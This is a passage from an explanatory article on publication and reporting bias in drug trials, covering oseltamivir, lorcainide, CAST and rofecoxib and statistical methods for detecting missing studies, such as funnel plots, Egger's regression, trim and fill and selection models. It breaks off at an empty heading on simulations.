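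Both teams analysed largely the same trials, and much of their disagreement was over which patients to count. Jefferson and colleagues included all randomised patients, whereas the results above from Dobson and colleagues cover only those who had influenza. In one of the two main trials, about a third of patients did not have influenza, and an antiviral drug can hardly help someone with a different illness. Including these patients dilutes any effect the drug has on influenza, but it reflects what happens when a doctor prescribes without a test.

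But the trials identified influenza partly by a fourfold rise in antibodies, and patients on oseltamivir were 8% less likely to show one. Some who had influenza and took the drug may therefore have been misclassified as uninfected. If any of them were admitted to hospital, the analysis would omit those admissions from the oseltamivir group without a matching omission from the placebo group, and randomisation would no longer protect the comparison from bias.

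*Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) combined Roche's trials with newer ones from other sponsors, for a total of 15 trials and 6,166 infected patients aged 12 or over. The risk of hospital admission on oseltamivir was 0.79 times the risk without it, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.29. Only 0.8% of the comparison group was admitted, so even the lower end of that interval would mean about 4 fewer admissions per 1,000 patients. Hanula and colleagues concluded, with moderate certainty, that the drug has little or no effect on admissions.

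Roche's own trials gave a risk ratio of 0.50 (0.25 to 0.97), a significant benefit. When Hanula and colleagues counted everyone in those trials, infected or not, the ratio rose to 0.68 (0.40 to 1.14) and was no longer significant. Dilution and misclassification would both raise the ratio, so this comparison cannot show which was responsible. The paper gives a ratio of 0.51 for the other sponsors' trials, which must be a misprint, since two groups of trials with ratios of about 0.5 cannot produce the overall ratio of 0.79. Working backwards from that overall ratio gives roughly 1.3, with an interval wide enough to include a substantial benefit. Hanula and colleagues suggest that the two groups may differ because newer tests detect milder infections and resistance to the drug has become more common.

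They calculate that a trial in higher-risk patients would need about 15,000 participants to detect a 30% reduction in hospital admissions. A trial that large is feasible, since a British trial of COVID-19 treatments recruited more than 25,000 people in under five months.

Unlike in the reboxetine case, the unpublished oseltamivir trials were not a hidden set of failures, though Roche did withhold the full reports for years. Kaiser and colleagues had included these trials in their average from the start, and on hospital admissions Roche's trials still favour the drug more than anyone else's do. Without the reports, outsiders could not see how loosely the investigators had defined complications or how few admissions the claim depended on. Eight of the 15 trials in the 2023 analysis came from unpublished Roche reports, so even the best current estimate would have been much weaker without their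 release.

### Deaths in severe influenza

The trials mostly enrolled people with mild illness, while a pandemic stockpile is meant largely for the severely ill. Evidence about deaths therefore comes from observational studies, in which doctors decide who receives the drug. The largest, *Effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors in reducing mortality* (Muthuri and colleagues, 2014), was funded by Roche and used records of more than 29,000 patients admitted to hospital during the 2009 pandemic. The odds of death were about a fifth lower among patients who had received a neuraminidase inhibitor, the class of drugs that includes oseltamivir.

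Members of the Cochrane team disputed the statistical methods. In such studies, a patient who dies soon after admission, before anyone has prescribed the drug, can be counted as an untreated death. Patients who receive the drug have survived long enough to get it, which can make it look protective even if it does nothing.

Official advice changed little in 2014, according to a timeline kept by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), whose director co-wrote the Cochrane review. NICE saw no reason to revise its recommendations, and England's chief medical officer defended the stockpile. Three specialists argued in the *Lancet* that the trials were never designed to measure effects on severe illness. The Cochrane reviewers replied that observational studies are more prone to bias. Fiona Godlee, the BMJ's editor, called for a randomised trial in the next pandemic.

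The Cochrane review could not show that oseltamivir fails in severe influenza, but that does not make the observational estimates reliable. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* recommends stockpiling the drug for severe cases but acknowledges that nobody has explained how a drug with such modest effects in healthy people could prevent so many deaths.

The World Health Organization's current *Clinical practice guidelines for influenza* (2024) conditionally recommends oseltamivir for severe seasonal influenza, within 48 hours of first symptoms. *Summary of WHO clinical practice guidelines for influenza* reports that the systematic reviews behind the guideline's treatment advice provided evidence of only low to very low certainty. For patients with milder illness who are at high risk of getting worse, the guideline favours a newer drug, baloxavir. It recommends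 no antiviral for those at low risk, the group in whom Roche's trials had shown that oseltamivir relieved symptoms about 17 hours sooner.

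## Lorcainide and rofecoxib: deaths and unreported safety signals

The dispute over oseltamivir concerned a few dozen hospital admissions among thousands of patients, and the evidence on a drug's serious harms is often just as thin. A trial's primary outcome is usually a benefit, and investigators recruit only enough patients to measure that. A serious harm may affect only one patient in several hundred, so one trial may have two cases and the next none, and investigators who see a case can reasonably attribute it to chance. Journal articles then leave out much of what investigators observed. *Reporting bias in medical research* cites an analysis of 192 drug trials in which only 46% of the papers stated how often patients had stopped treatment because of particular toxic effects, a detail that reporting guidelines now call for.

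Even if no patient in a trial suffers a particular harm, the drug may still carry a substantial risk of it. Suppose none of the 100 patients taking the drug in the knee-pain example has a heart attack. If each patient's true risk were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 0.03. For n patients, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A risk of 3%, which the trial can't rule out, would mean 30,000 heart attacks if a million people took the drug. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 patients with no heart attacks. Heart attacks are harder still to study because they also happen to people who take no drug, so investigators have to show that the drug makes them more common.

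### Lorcainide

In the 1970s doctors knew that disturbances of heart rhythm (arrhythmias) were common after a heart attack and often preceded death, which suggested that a drug that suppressed them would save lives. John Hampton, a cardiologist in Nottingham, and his colleagues tested one such drug, lorcainide, in a trial that ended in 1980. Hampton later described the trial for the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of testing treatments. The team recruited about 100 patients, which they expected to be enough to show a 25% reduction in serious arrhythmias but too few to detect any effect on deaths.

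Lorcainide suppressed arrhythmias, but 9 of the 48 patients assigned to it died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a later critique of trials like this one, calculates a p-value of 0.01 for the difference in deaths. It also shows how much the main result depended on which patients remained in the trial. By the sixth week, deaths and withdrawals had reduced the arrhythmia comparison to 24 patients on lorcainide, 2 of whom had serious arrhythmias, and 34 on placebo, 13 of whom did. Because this comparison excluded patients who had died, it did not count deaths against lorcainide.

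The investigators had reasons not to worry. About 10% of all the patients had died, as they expected, and the causes of death showed no obvious pattern. An even split would have been five deaths in each group, so part of the gap may reflect unusually good luck in the placebo group. The investigators also followed a sound rule of trial methods, that a difference in an outcome nobody specified in advance is only a hypothesis for further study. The rule guards against chance findings, but here it led them to set aside their most important observation.

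They sent the paper to the *Lancet* and then to two or three cardiology journals, which all rejected it immediately. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial, cardiologists became more interested in drugs that dissolve clots, and the team forgot about the paper. In 1993 somebody remembered it during a coffee break. The leading journals rejected it again, so the team added the words "publication bias" to the title, and the *International Journal of Cardiology* published it that year, with A. J. Cowley as first author.

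The trial became a standard example of publication bias, but it does not fit the definition well, because its result on the primary outcome was favourable and Hampton mostly blames fashion for the rejections. He later wrote that nobody can know whether the drug or chance caused the deaths, but that in retrospect the drug seems more likely.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best evidence for that judgement comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested encainide and flecainide, both closely related to lorcainide, and a third drug, moricizine. The investigators first tried the drugs in patients who had had a heart attack, and randomised only those whose arrhythmias a drug suppressed. These were the patients who should have benefited if suppressing arrhythmias saved lives.

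Investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reported that in the final analysis, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The trial continued with moricizine, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the investigators stopped that part early too, because too many patients had died in their first two weeks on the drug.

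CAST found that patients on the drugs had 2.4 times the risk of death, whereas the lorcainide trial had found nine times the risk. The smaller lorcainide trial probably overestimated the increase, as small trials with striking results tend to do, even if it was right that the risk rose.

Accounts of the lorcainide trial often include a very large death toll. *Reporting bias in medical research* cites Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* on the damage that anti-arrhythmic drugs did in the United States. Hampton's figure of tens of thousands of early deaths refers to those that doctors might have avoided by pooling the already available trials of these drugs. Both claims concern the drugs as a whole, and neither is an estimate of how many people would have lived if the lorcainide trial had been published in 1980.

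Estimating the total number of deaths caused by these drugs requires an excess death rate and a number of users. CAST found 4.8 excess deaths per 100 patients, so 10,000 deaths would require roughly 200,000 users at the same risk as CAST's patients. Doctors also prescribed the drugs to people who had never had a heart attack, whose risk CAST did not measure.

Blaming the deaths on one missing paper assumes that cardiologists would have taken ten deaths in a small trial seriously, when the investigators had not, and would then have stopped prescribing other drugs because of them. Chalmers (2015), in *The true lorcainide story*, gives a strong reason to doubt this. Systematic reviews from the late 1980s had already suggested, without the lorcainide data, that anti-arrhythmic drugs were likely to be lethal, and doctors kept using them. In the 1988 review, which pooled 14 trials, the odds of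 early death were about a third higher on the drug, although the confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase.

Hampton thinks his trial would have strengthened these reviews, but the two he cites, from 1988 and 1989, covered only lidocaine, an older drug, so a trial of lorcainide probably would not have qualified for either. His trial belonged in a broader review such as Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993), which concluded that routine use of this class of drugs after a heart attack increased mortality. By then CAST had settled the question for encainide and flecainide.

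### VIGOR and the missing heart attacks

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in 1999. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers block two related enzymes, COX-1, which helps to protect the stomach lining, and COX-2, which produces inflammation. Rofecoxib blocked mainly COX-2, so it was expected to give the same relief with fewer ulcers and bleeds. But COX-1 also helps blood to clot, so a drug that left it alone might give less protection against heart attacks than the older painkillers.

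Merck tested the promise in a trial called VIGOR, which compared a high dose of rofecoxib with the older drug naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported that rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach problems, from 4.5 to 2.1 per 100 patient-years. The paper reported heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, and described the difference as a reduction with naproxen rather than an increase with rofecoxib.

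Those percentages omitted three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published the paper, and five years later its editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), set out the effect of the omission in *Expression of Concern*. The table uses their figures.

| Patients | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
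|---|---|---|---|
| All, as published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All, with the three added | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| No medical need for aspirin, as published | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| No medical need for aspirin, with the three added | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

Even without the missing events, the overall risk was more than four times as high. The omission mattered more for patients with no history of heart disease or stroke that would call for aspirin, who made up 96% of the trial. Bombardier and colleagues had reported no significant difference in this group, which let doctors believe that the danger was confined to people already at risk. With all the events included, the estimated risk for this group is threefold, which gives little reassurance even though the confidence interval just includes 1.

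Merck argued, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Trials normally have a cut-off date, but the published rates of stomach problems imply about 2,700 patient-years of follow-up in each group, while the editors put the follow-up for the published heart attacks at about 2,300. The investigators evidently used a longer follow-up period for the drug's benefit than for its harm.

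Curfman and colleagues had known about the three events since 2001, when the FDA made them public, but had assumed that the authors learned of them too late to include them. In November 2005 they saw a memo, obtained by subpoena in a lawsuit, showing that at least two authors had known about the events more than four months before publication, with two rounds of revision still to come. The editors also had a disk containing an earlier draft. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the journal's managing editor found the disk days after Merck withdrew the drug, and established that someone had removed heart attack data two days before the paper was submitted.

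### Whether naproxen protected the heart

Merck explained the result by saying that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, much as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib had not caused any. This was biologically plausible, since naproxen stops blood platelets from clumping and rofecoxib does not. But VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data could not show whether Merck was right.

To account for the fivefold difference by itself, however, naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and found that its users had a 14% lower risk (95% confidence interval 1% to 25%). Merck-funded studies found more protection than the others. If naproxen does reduce heart attacks by 14%, the fivefold difference in VIGOR means that rofecoxib raises the risk to about 4.3 times that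 of no treatment. Observational studies can be wrong by more than their confidence intervals suggest, but these would have to be very wrong for Merck's explanation to be right.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Trials with a placebo group could have tested that explanation directly, and Merck was already running some because it hoped that rofecoxib might slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. One trial enrolled 692 patients who already had the disease, and another enrolled 1,457 older people with mild memory problems. Both tested 25 mg a day, half the dose in VIGOR. The drug didn't help in either trial, and in the prevention trial, people on rofecoxib were significantly more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease than people on placebo.

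*Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares three accounts of the deaths in these trials, using documents that Kronmal obtained while working for a lawyer who was suing Merck. Each cell in the table gives deaths on rofecoxib, then deaths on placebo.

| Account | Treatment trial | Prevention trial |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 and 3 | 21 and 9 |
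| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 and 8 | 15 and 9 |
| Journal articles, 2004 and 2005 | 9 and 2 | 24 and 15 during treatment, 17 and 5 afterwards |

The internal intention-to-treat analysis counted every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they later stopped taking the drug. This matters for measuring harms because people who feel ill tend to stop taking a drug and may die of its effects weeks later. In this analysis, rofecoxib roughly tripled the risk of death, with a hazard ratio of 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77).

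In its report to the FDA, Merck counted deaths in the prevention trial only during treatment and for 14 days afterwards, which removed six deaths from the rofecoxib group and none from the placebo group. In the treatment trial, it counted deaths until three months after the trial ended, which added one death on rofecoxib and five on placebo. Each choice may be justifiable, but both made the drug look safer. The reported totals, 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo, give a risk ratio of about 1.7 with a confidence interval of roughly 0.95 to 3.1, which a company could more plausibly attribute to chance.

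The journal articles described rofecoxib as well tolerated and included no statistical test of the deaths. A careful reader of the 2005 article could have added up the deaths and found about twice as many on rofecoxib (24 + 17 = 41) as on placebo (15 + 5 = 20).

In December 2001 the FDA asked Merck whether the trial's safety board and ethics committees knew about the excess deaths. Merck replied that the differences were small and most consistent with chance. It said that it had not told the ethics committees and that the prevention trial had no safety board. The trial continued until 2003. Psaty and Kronmal believe an independent board would have stopped it early.

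According to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*, a lawyer for Merck said the company had already rebutted these allegations in court, and the company noted that it later gave the FDA the revised mortality data. Psaty and Kronmal agree that the FDA received the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, two years after Merck's statistician had calculated them. Kronmal worked for the plaintiffs, which is a reason to check his analysis of the final data, in which he counted 57 deaths on rofecoxib and 29 on placebo. His role gives less reason to doubt the April 2001 result, because Merck produced it.

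### When the pooled trials revealed the risk

Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004 because of a trial called APPROVe, which was testing whether three years of the drug would prevent growths in the bowel from returning. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), covers 2,587 patients. The drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke compared with placebo, so naproxen could not explain the result.

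Jüni and colleagues asked whether anyone could have detected rofecoxib's heart attack risk sooner. They used cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the average each time. Single trials had little chance of revealing the risk. The comparison groups typically had 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. If rofecoxib doubled that rate, a six-week trial with 200 patients on the drug would have only about a one in fifteen chance of a heart attack among them.

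| Data available | Patients | Heart attacks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| With VIGOR added, 2000 | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| End of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |
| End of 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

By the end of 2000 the pooled relative risk was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33), and Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. That goes somewhat further than their data support, because the signal appears only once VIGOR is included, so the pooled estimate has the same problem as the naproxen comparison. In trials against placebo the relative risk was 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12). The difference between the types of comparison was not statistically significant, but with so few heart attacks a significant result was unlikely.

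Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided this problem in 2009 by pooling only the 30 placebo-controlled trials, including unpublished ones. They counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. By December 2000, the rate was 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo, but the confidence interval was wide (0.93 to 5.81). The ratio was 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) by June 2001 and 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) by April 2002. Merck told MDedge, a medical news site, that the methods were flawed and the conclusions incorrect. Ross and his co-authors had all worked as consultants for people suing the company.

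Repeatedly recalculating the average raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many outcomes does, so the borderline p-value of June 2001 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. Judging by the two analyses together, there was good reason to suspect a risk by the end of 2000, and by the spring of 2002 the placebo trials alone made it hard to dismiss. Merck did publish a pooled analysis in November 2001, which found extra risk only in comparisons with naproxen. Jüni and colleagues suggest that this analysis missed the danger partly because it combined heart attacks with other events, such as strokes, that rofecoxib had not clearly increased in those trials.

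### Estimates of the harm

More than 80 million people took rofecoxib. In the APPROVe trial, patients on the drug had 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies these figures to get a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. But APPROVe's patients were due to take the drug for three years, and many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks. If the average user took rofecoxib for three months and the risk built up evenly, the same method would give about 110,000.

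In 2005 David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues produced the best-known American estimate, that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease. Their study compared 8,143 members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health care organisation, who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar members who did not. But they calculated the national total by applying the relative risks from Merck's own trials to the number of American prescriptions and to the rates of heart attack in other studies of painkiller users.

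The estimated totals depend heavily on how likely patients were to have a heart attack without the drug. Jüni and colleagues calculated that a year of rofecoxib would cause one heart attack for every 556 people as healthy as those in the trials, but one for every 70 patients in Tennessee's public insurance programme, many of whom already had heart disease. The totals could therefore be wrong by a large factor, although even the lower ones amount to a great deal of illness.

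### What would have exposed the risks sooner

The remedy for lorcainide was to publish the trial. Its ten deaths could not have been conclusive on their own, but a reviewer could have combined them with the deaths in other trials of similar drugs.

Publishing all 20 heart attacks in VIGOR would have helped less. The FDA posted a review that included them in February 2001, eleven weeks after the VIGOR paper appeared, but rofecoxib stayed on sale for another three and a half years, according to the timeline in CMAJ. Someone independent of Merck needed to pool the safety data from every trial as it came in. Jüni and colleagues wanted drug regulators to do this continuously, and they could do their own analysis only because they had access to the FDA's files.

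Independent reviewers needed access to the data from the Alzheimer's trials while patients were still taking the drug. In the prevention trial, another 20 people assigned to rofecoxib and 12 assigned to placebo died after Merck's statistician had reported the tripled risk. Psaty and Kronmal recommend a safety monitoring board for every large trial, and an intention-to-treat analysis of harms even where the protocol plans a different one. Such a board is not always enough, since VIGOR had one. A law Congress passed in 2007, after the Vioxx affair, requires companies to post their trial results, but they usually post them after a trial has ended.

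## Estimating what is missing from the studies that can be seen

Reviewers of a surgical procedure, a psychological therapy or an old drug often have only the journal articles, without regulator's files like those on rofecoxib. Statisticians have therefore tried to estimate from the published studies how many studies are missing and what those studies found.

Rosenthal's 1979 calculation, now known as the fail-safe N, was an early attempt. It gives the number of hidden studies, averaging no effect, that would make a significant pooled result non-significant:

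N = (Σz)² / 1.645² − k

k is the number of published studies, and z is each study's estimate divided by its standard error. In the forty knee-pain trials, where journals published only the 12 significant ones, the z-values average about 2.6 and N is about 345. Rosenthal regarded a finding as safe if N exceeded 5k + 10. That threshold is 70 for 12 studies, so the knee-pain result passes easily even though its effect is exaggerated.

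Methodologists now advise against the fail-safe N, mainly because it addresses only whether the pooled result is significant, not the size of the effect. It also assumes that the unpublished studies average zero. If a drug does nothing and journals publish the trials that happened to favor it most, the unpublished trials average slightly less than zero, so fewer of them than the fail-safe N would overturn the result.

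### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis. The most precise studies are at the top. Small studies scatter more widely because luck affects them more, but luck is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, so the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* adds that about 95% of the points should lie within 1.96 standard errors of the average, provided that all the trials estimate the same effect.

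Selective publication removes points from one side. The table shows what would happen if the knee-pain trials came in three sizes, the true effect was 0.20, and journals published only significant benefits.

| Patients per arm | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Share published | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 11% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 29% | 0.37 |
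| 400 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 81% | 0.22 |

A trial with 25 patients per arm needs a very lucky result to reach significance, while a trial with 400 per arm usually reaches it without one, so smaller published trials have estimates further to the right of the true effect. All forty trials in the original example had 100 patients per arm, so their points would lie in a single row and the plot would have no funnel shape.

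Some reviewers add contour lines to a funnel plot to show where results become statistically significant. Publication bias is a more likely explanation for points missing from the non-significant areas than for points missing from the significant ones.

### Egger's regression

Reviewers often disagree about whether a funnel plot looks symmetrical. Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, replaced visual judgement with a regression line:

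y/s = a + b × (1/s)

Here y is a trial's estimate and s its standard error. Multiplying both sides by s gives y = b + a × s, which is easier to interpret. The slope b is the predicted result of an infinitely large trial, whose standard error would be zero. The intercept a measures how far the trials' estimates are from that prediction, in units of their own standard errors. In a symmetrical funnel, a is close to zero. If a reviewer found equal numbers of published trials of each size in the table above, a would be just over 2.

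Egger and colleagues found eight topics on which a large trial had followed a meta-analysis. In four of them, the meta-analysis had found a larger benefit than the large trial did. Three of those four meta-analyses had significantly asymmetrical funnel plots. The fourth, on aspirin for preventing pre-eclampsia, included only six trials, and its plot became asymmetrical when the researchers added nine later trials. None of the four meta-analyses that agreed with the large trial had a significantly asymmetrical plot.

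They also tested 75 other meta-analyses and found significant asymmetry in 14 of 37 from leading journals and 5 of 38 from Cochrane. The Cochrane figure is weak evidence of bias. Egger and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant, which would flag about 4 of 38 unbiased reviews by chance, and they ran two versions of the regression and kept whichever intercept was further from zero. The average intercept in the Cochrane reviews was −0.24, with a confidence interval that included zero, against −1.00 (−1.50 to −0.49) in the journals. (The intercepts are negative because a benefit meant lower odds of a bad outcome.)

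Asymmetry can also arise when no studies are missing. Small trials tend to be less rigorous, which can exaggerate effects. They may also enrol sicker patients, who have more to gain, or deliver a treatment more intensively than a large trial can. In a reply to *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998) argued that asymmetry in one plot probably reflected real differences of this kind.

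Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009) argue in *Assessment of regression-based methods to adjust for publication bias* that, whether small trials are biased or merely unusual, the predicted result of a very large trial is a better guide to what a treatment will do in wide use. This is reasonable for a national policy, but the correction might mislead a doctor whose patients resemble those in the small trials.

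### Trim and fill

Trim and fill tries to restore the missing half of the funnel:

1. Calculate the average effect, and estimate from the ranking of the trials' distances from it how many favourable trials have no counterpart on the other side.
2. Remove that many of the most favourable trials and recalculate the average. Repeat until the number stops changing.
3. Put the removed trials back, and add an invented mirror image of each on the opposite side of the new average.
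4. Calculate the average and its confidence interval from the enlarged set.

Trim and fill assumes that the missing trials are mirror images of the most favourable ones. But a journal that selects for significance also excludes ordinary results near the middle of the curve. If the 12 published knee-pain trials were spaced as the bell curve predicts, the two common versions of the method would add either no trials or one, although 28 are missing. The estimate would fall from 0.37 to no lower than 0.35.

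### Selection models

A selection model includes an explicit assumption about how trials come to be published. In a simple version, all trials estimate the same true effect θ. Journals publish non-significant trials with relative probability w, so that w = 1 means no bias and w = 0.5 means that a non-significant trial has half a significant trial's chance of publication. The likelihood of a published trial with estimate y is then

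v × f(y) / [P + w(1 − P)]

In this formula, f(y) is the height at y of a bell curve centred on θ, with the trial's standard error as its standard deviation. The factor v is 1 if the trial is significant and w if it is not. P, which depends on θ, is the probability that a trial of this size would be significant. The denominator is the overall chance of publication for such a trial, and dividing by it accounts for the unpublished trials. Multiplying the terms for all the published trials gives the total likelihood, and a computer searches for the θ and w that maximize it.

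When trials are of equal size, the best w for a given θ is the ratio of non-significant to significant trials in print, divided by the ratio that θ would produce without selection. At the publication rates seen among HIV trials, the forty knee-pain trials leave about 1.34 non-significant trials in print for each significant one. Without selection, a true effect of 0.20 would produce 2.41 for each significant one. Dividing gives a w of 0.55, which matches the ratio of the HIV publication rates, 41% for non-significant trials and 74% for significant ones. Each θ implies a different w, and the spread of the estimates within the significant and non-significant groups shows which pair fits best.

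When journals publish only the 12 significant trials, w = 0 fits best whatever the true effect is. The best-fitting θ is then the value at which significant trials would have the same average effect as the published ones. If the 12 trials have exactly the average expected under this selection (0.366 before rounding), the model recovers the true effect of 0.20.

But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.34, twice as wide as in an ordinary meta-analysis of the same trials. At the lower end, more than 300 trials would be missing, and at the upper end, about 6. The estimate is also very sensitive to the average effect in the published trials. An average of 0.33 would give a corrected effect of about zero, while an average of 0.40 would give 0.30. Chance could easily move the published average that far from its expected value, even though the journals in this example select trials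 exactly as the model assumes.

Practical versions allow the true effect to vary between trials and the chance of publication to change at several p-values. A fitted model can also reconstruct how the literature looked before selection. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) simulated 300 studies, of which 182 remained after selection, and the model's reconstruction closely matched the shape of the original distribution.

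A worst-case bound can be calculated without estimating w. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) calculates one by averaging only the results that do not significantly support the hypothesis, as if the significant ones were infinitely more likely to be published. At the HIV trials' publication rates, this bound for the knee-pain drug would be about 0.13. That is too low, but it would reassure a reviewer that publication bias alone had not created the benefit. The bound cannot be calculated where the bias is most severe, as with the 12 significant trials, because there are no other results to average.

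### PET-PEESE, p-curve and model averaging

The precision-effect test, or PET, estimates the true effect as b, the result Egger's line predicts for an infinitely large trial. With equal numbers of published trials of the three sizes in the table, PET gives 0.07, far below the true 0.20. The estimate is too low because the bias almost disappears among large trials, most of which are significant anyway, while a straight line keeps falling at the same rate. A variant called PEESE replaces the standard error with its square, so the line becomes a curve that flattens out among large trials, and the estimate here is 0.20.

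PET is more accurate than PEESE when the true effect is zero. *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control* therefore describes a combined rule, PET-PEESE, in which reviewers use PEESE if PET's estimate differs significantly from zero and otherwise keep PET's. This rule can lead reviewers to the wrong estimate. With a dozen trials, a PET estimate of 0.07 would usually be too imprecise to differ significantly from zero, so the reviewer would keep it instead of using PEESE.

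A p-curve uses only the significant results. If a drug does nothing, half of the significant p-values should fall below 0.025. A real effect makes low p-values more common, and in the example of 12 trials about 70% would fall below 0.025. Reviewers can estimate the effect size from this pattern. The calculation resembles a selection model with w fixed at zero, so it is similarly imprecise. It also ignores any non-significant trials that journals did publish.

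Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, or RoBMA, averages over many models instead of choosing one, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes a version with 36 models, which cover every combination of an effect or none, variation between studies or none, and nine accounts of publication bias: no bias, six selection models, PET and PEESE. RoBMA removes most of the evidence for precognition, which looks overwhelming when the published experiments are analysed without any correction.

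### Tests on the antidepressant trials

Turner's antidepressant trials allow a stricter test, because estimates can be checked against the FDA's data. In *Exploring and accounting for publication bias in mental health*, Mavridis and Salanti applied the main methods to both the journals' results and the FDA's. An ideal method would give about 0.31 in both columns.

| Method | Journals | FDA |
|---|---|---|
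| No correction | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Trim and fill | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.40) | 0.29 |
| Egger's line, extended to an infinitely large trial | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.34) |
| Selection model | 0.35 (0.31 to 0.39) | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.34) |

Every method lowered the journals' estimate. Trim and fill and the selection model removed about half of the exaggeration, while Egger's line removed far too much.

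The selection model needed outside estimates of how likely trials of different sizes were to be published, so Mavridis and Salanti asked nine psychiatrists. On average, they guessed that trials with 40 patients per arm had a 35–45% chance of being published and those with 400 had a 75–85% chance. In Turner's data, however, the published and unpublished trials were almost the same size. The model came fairly close to the truth despite the doubtful assumption that larger trials were more likely to be published, so its success here is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

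*Novel methods to deal with publication biases* (Moreno, Sutton, Turner and colleagues, 2009) used a regression on the square of the standard error, as PEESE does. The corrected effect was close to the FDA's figure, and closer than the trim and fill estimate. The contour lines on the funnel plot also pointed clearly to publication bias. The researchers concluded that both methods "worked convincingly", but cautioned that they had used a single dataset of industry trials and had assumed the FDA's data to be unbiased. Palmer, Peters and colleagues (2009) reproduce these caveats in *Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis*.

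The methods were less accurate for individual drugs, and a doctor choosing between drugs needs an estimate for each one. In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012) corrected the published results for each of 12 drugs, assuming that similar biases affected them all. The uncorrected effects averaged 0.42, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. Their selection model reduced the average to 0.34, but a regression on the standard error reduced it to 0.16 and underestimated the effect of every drug. For fluoxetine, which had no unpublished trials, the regression estimated an effect of 0.004, compared with the FDA's 0.26. The selection model was nearly right for escitalopram but estimated an effect of 0.36 for sertraline, compared with the FDA's 0.25.

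Trinquart and colleagues saw no sign in the funnel plots for any drug that smaller trials had larger effects, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. The published trials averaged only about four per drug, too few for a reliable test. Reviewers commonly avoid testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, and a non-significant test in a small meta-analysis is no evidence that the literature is complete. A reader's letter to the BMJ, *Publication bias need not lead to asymmetry in funnel plots*, accused a large 2018 review of antidepressants of relying on symmetrical plots to rule out publication bias.

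### Simulations

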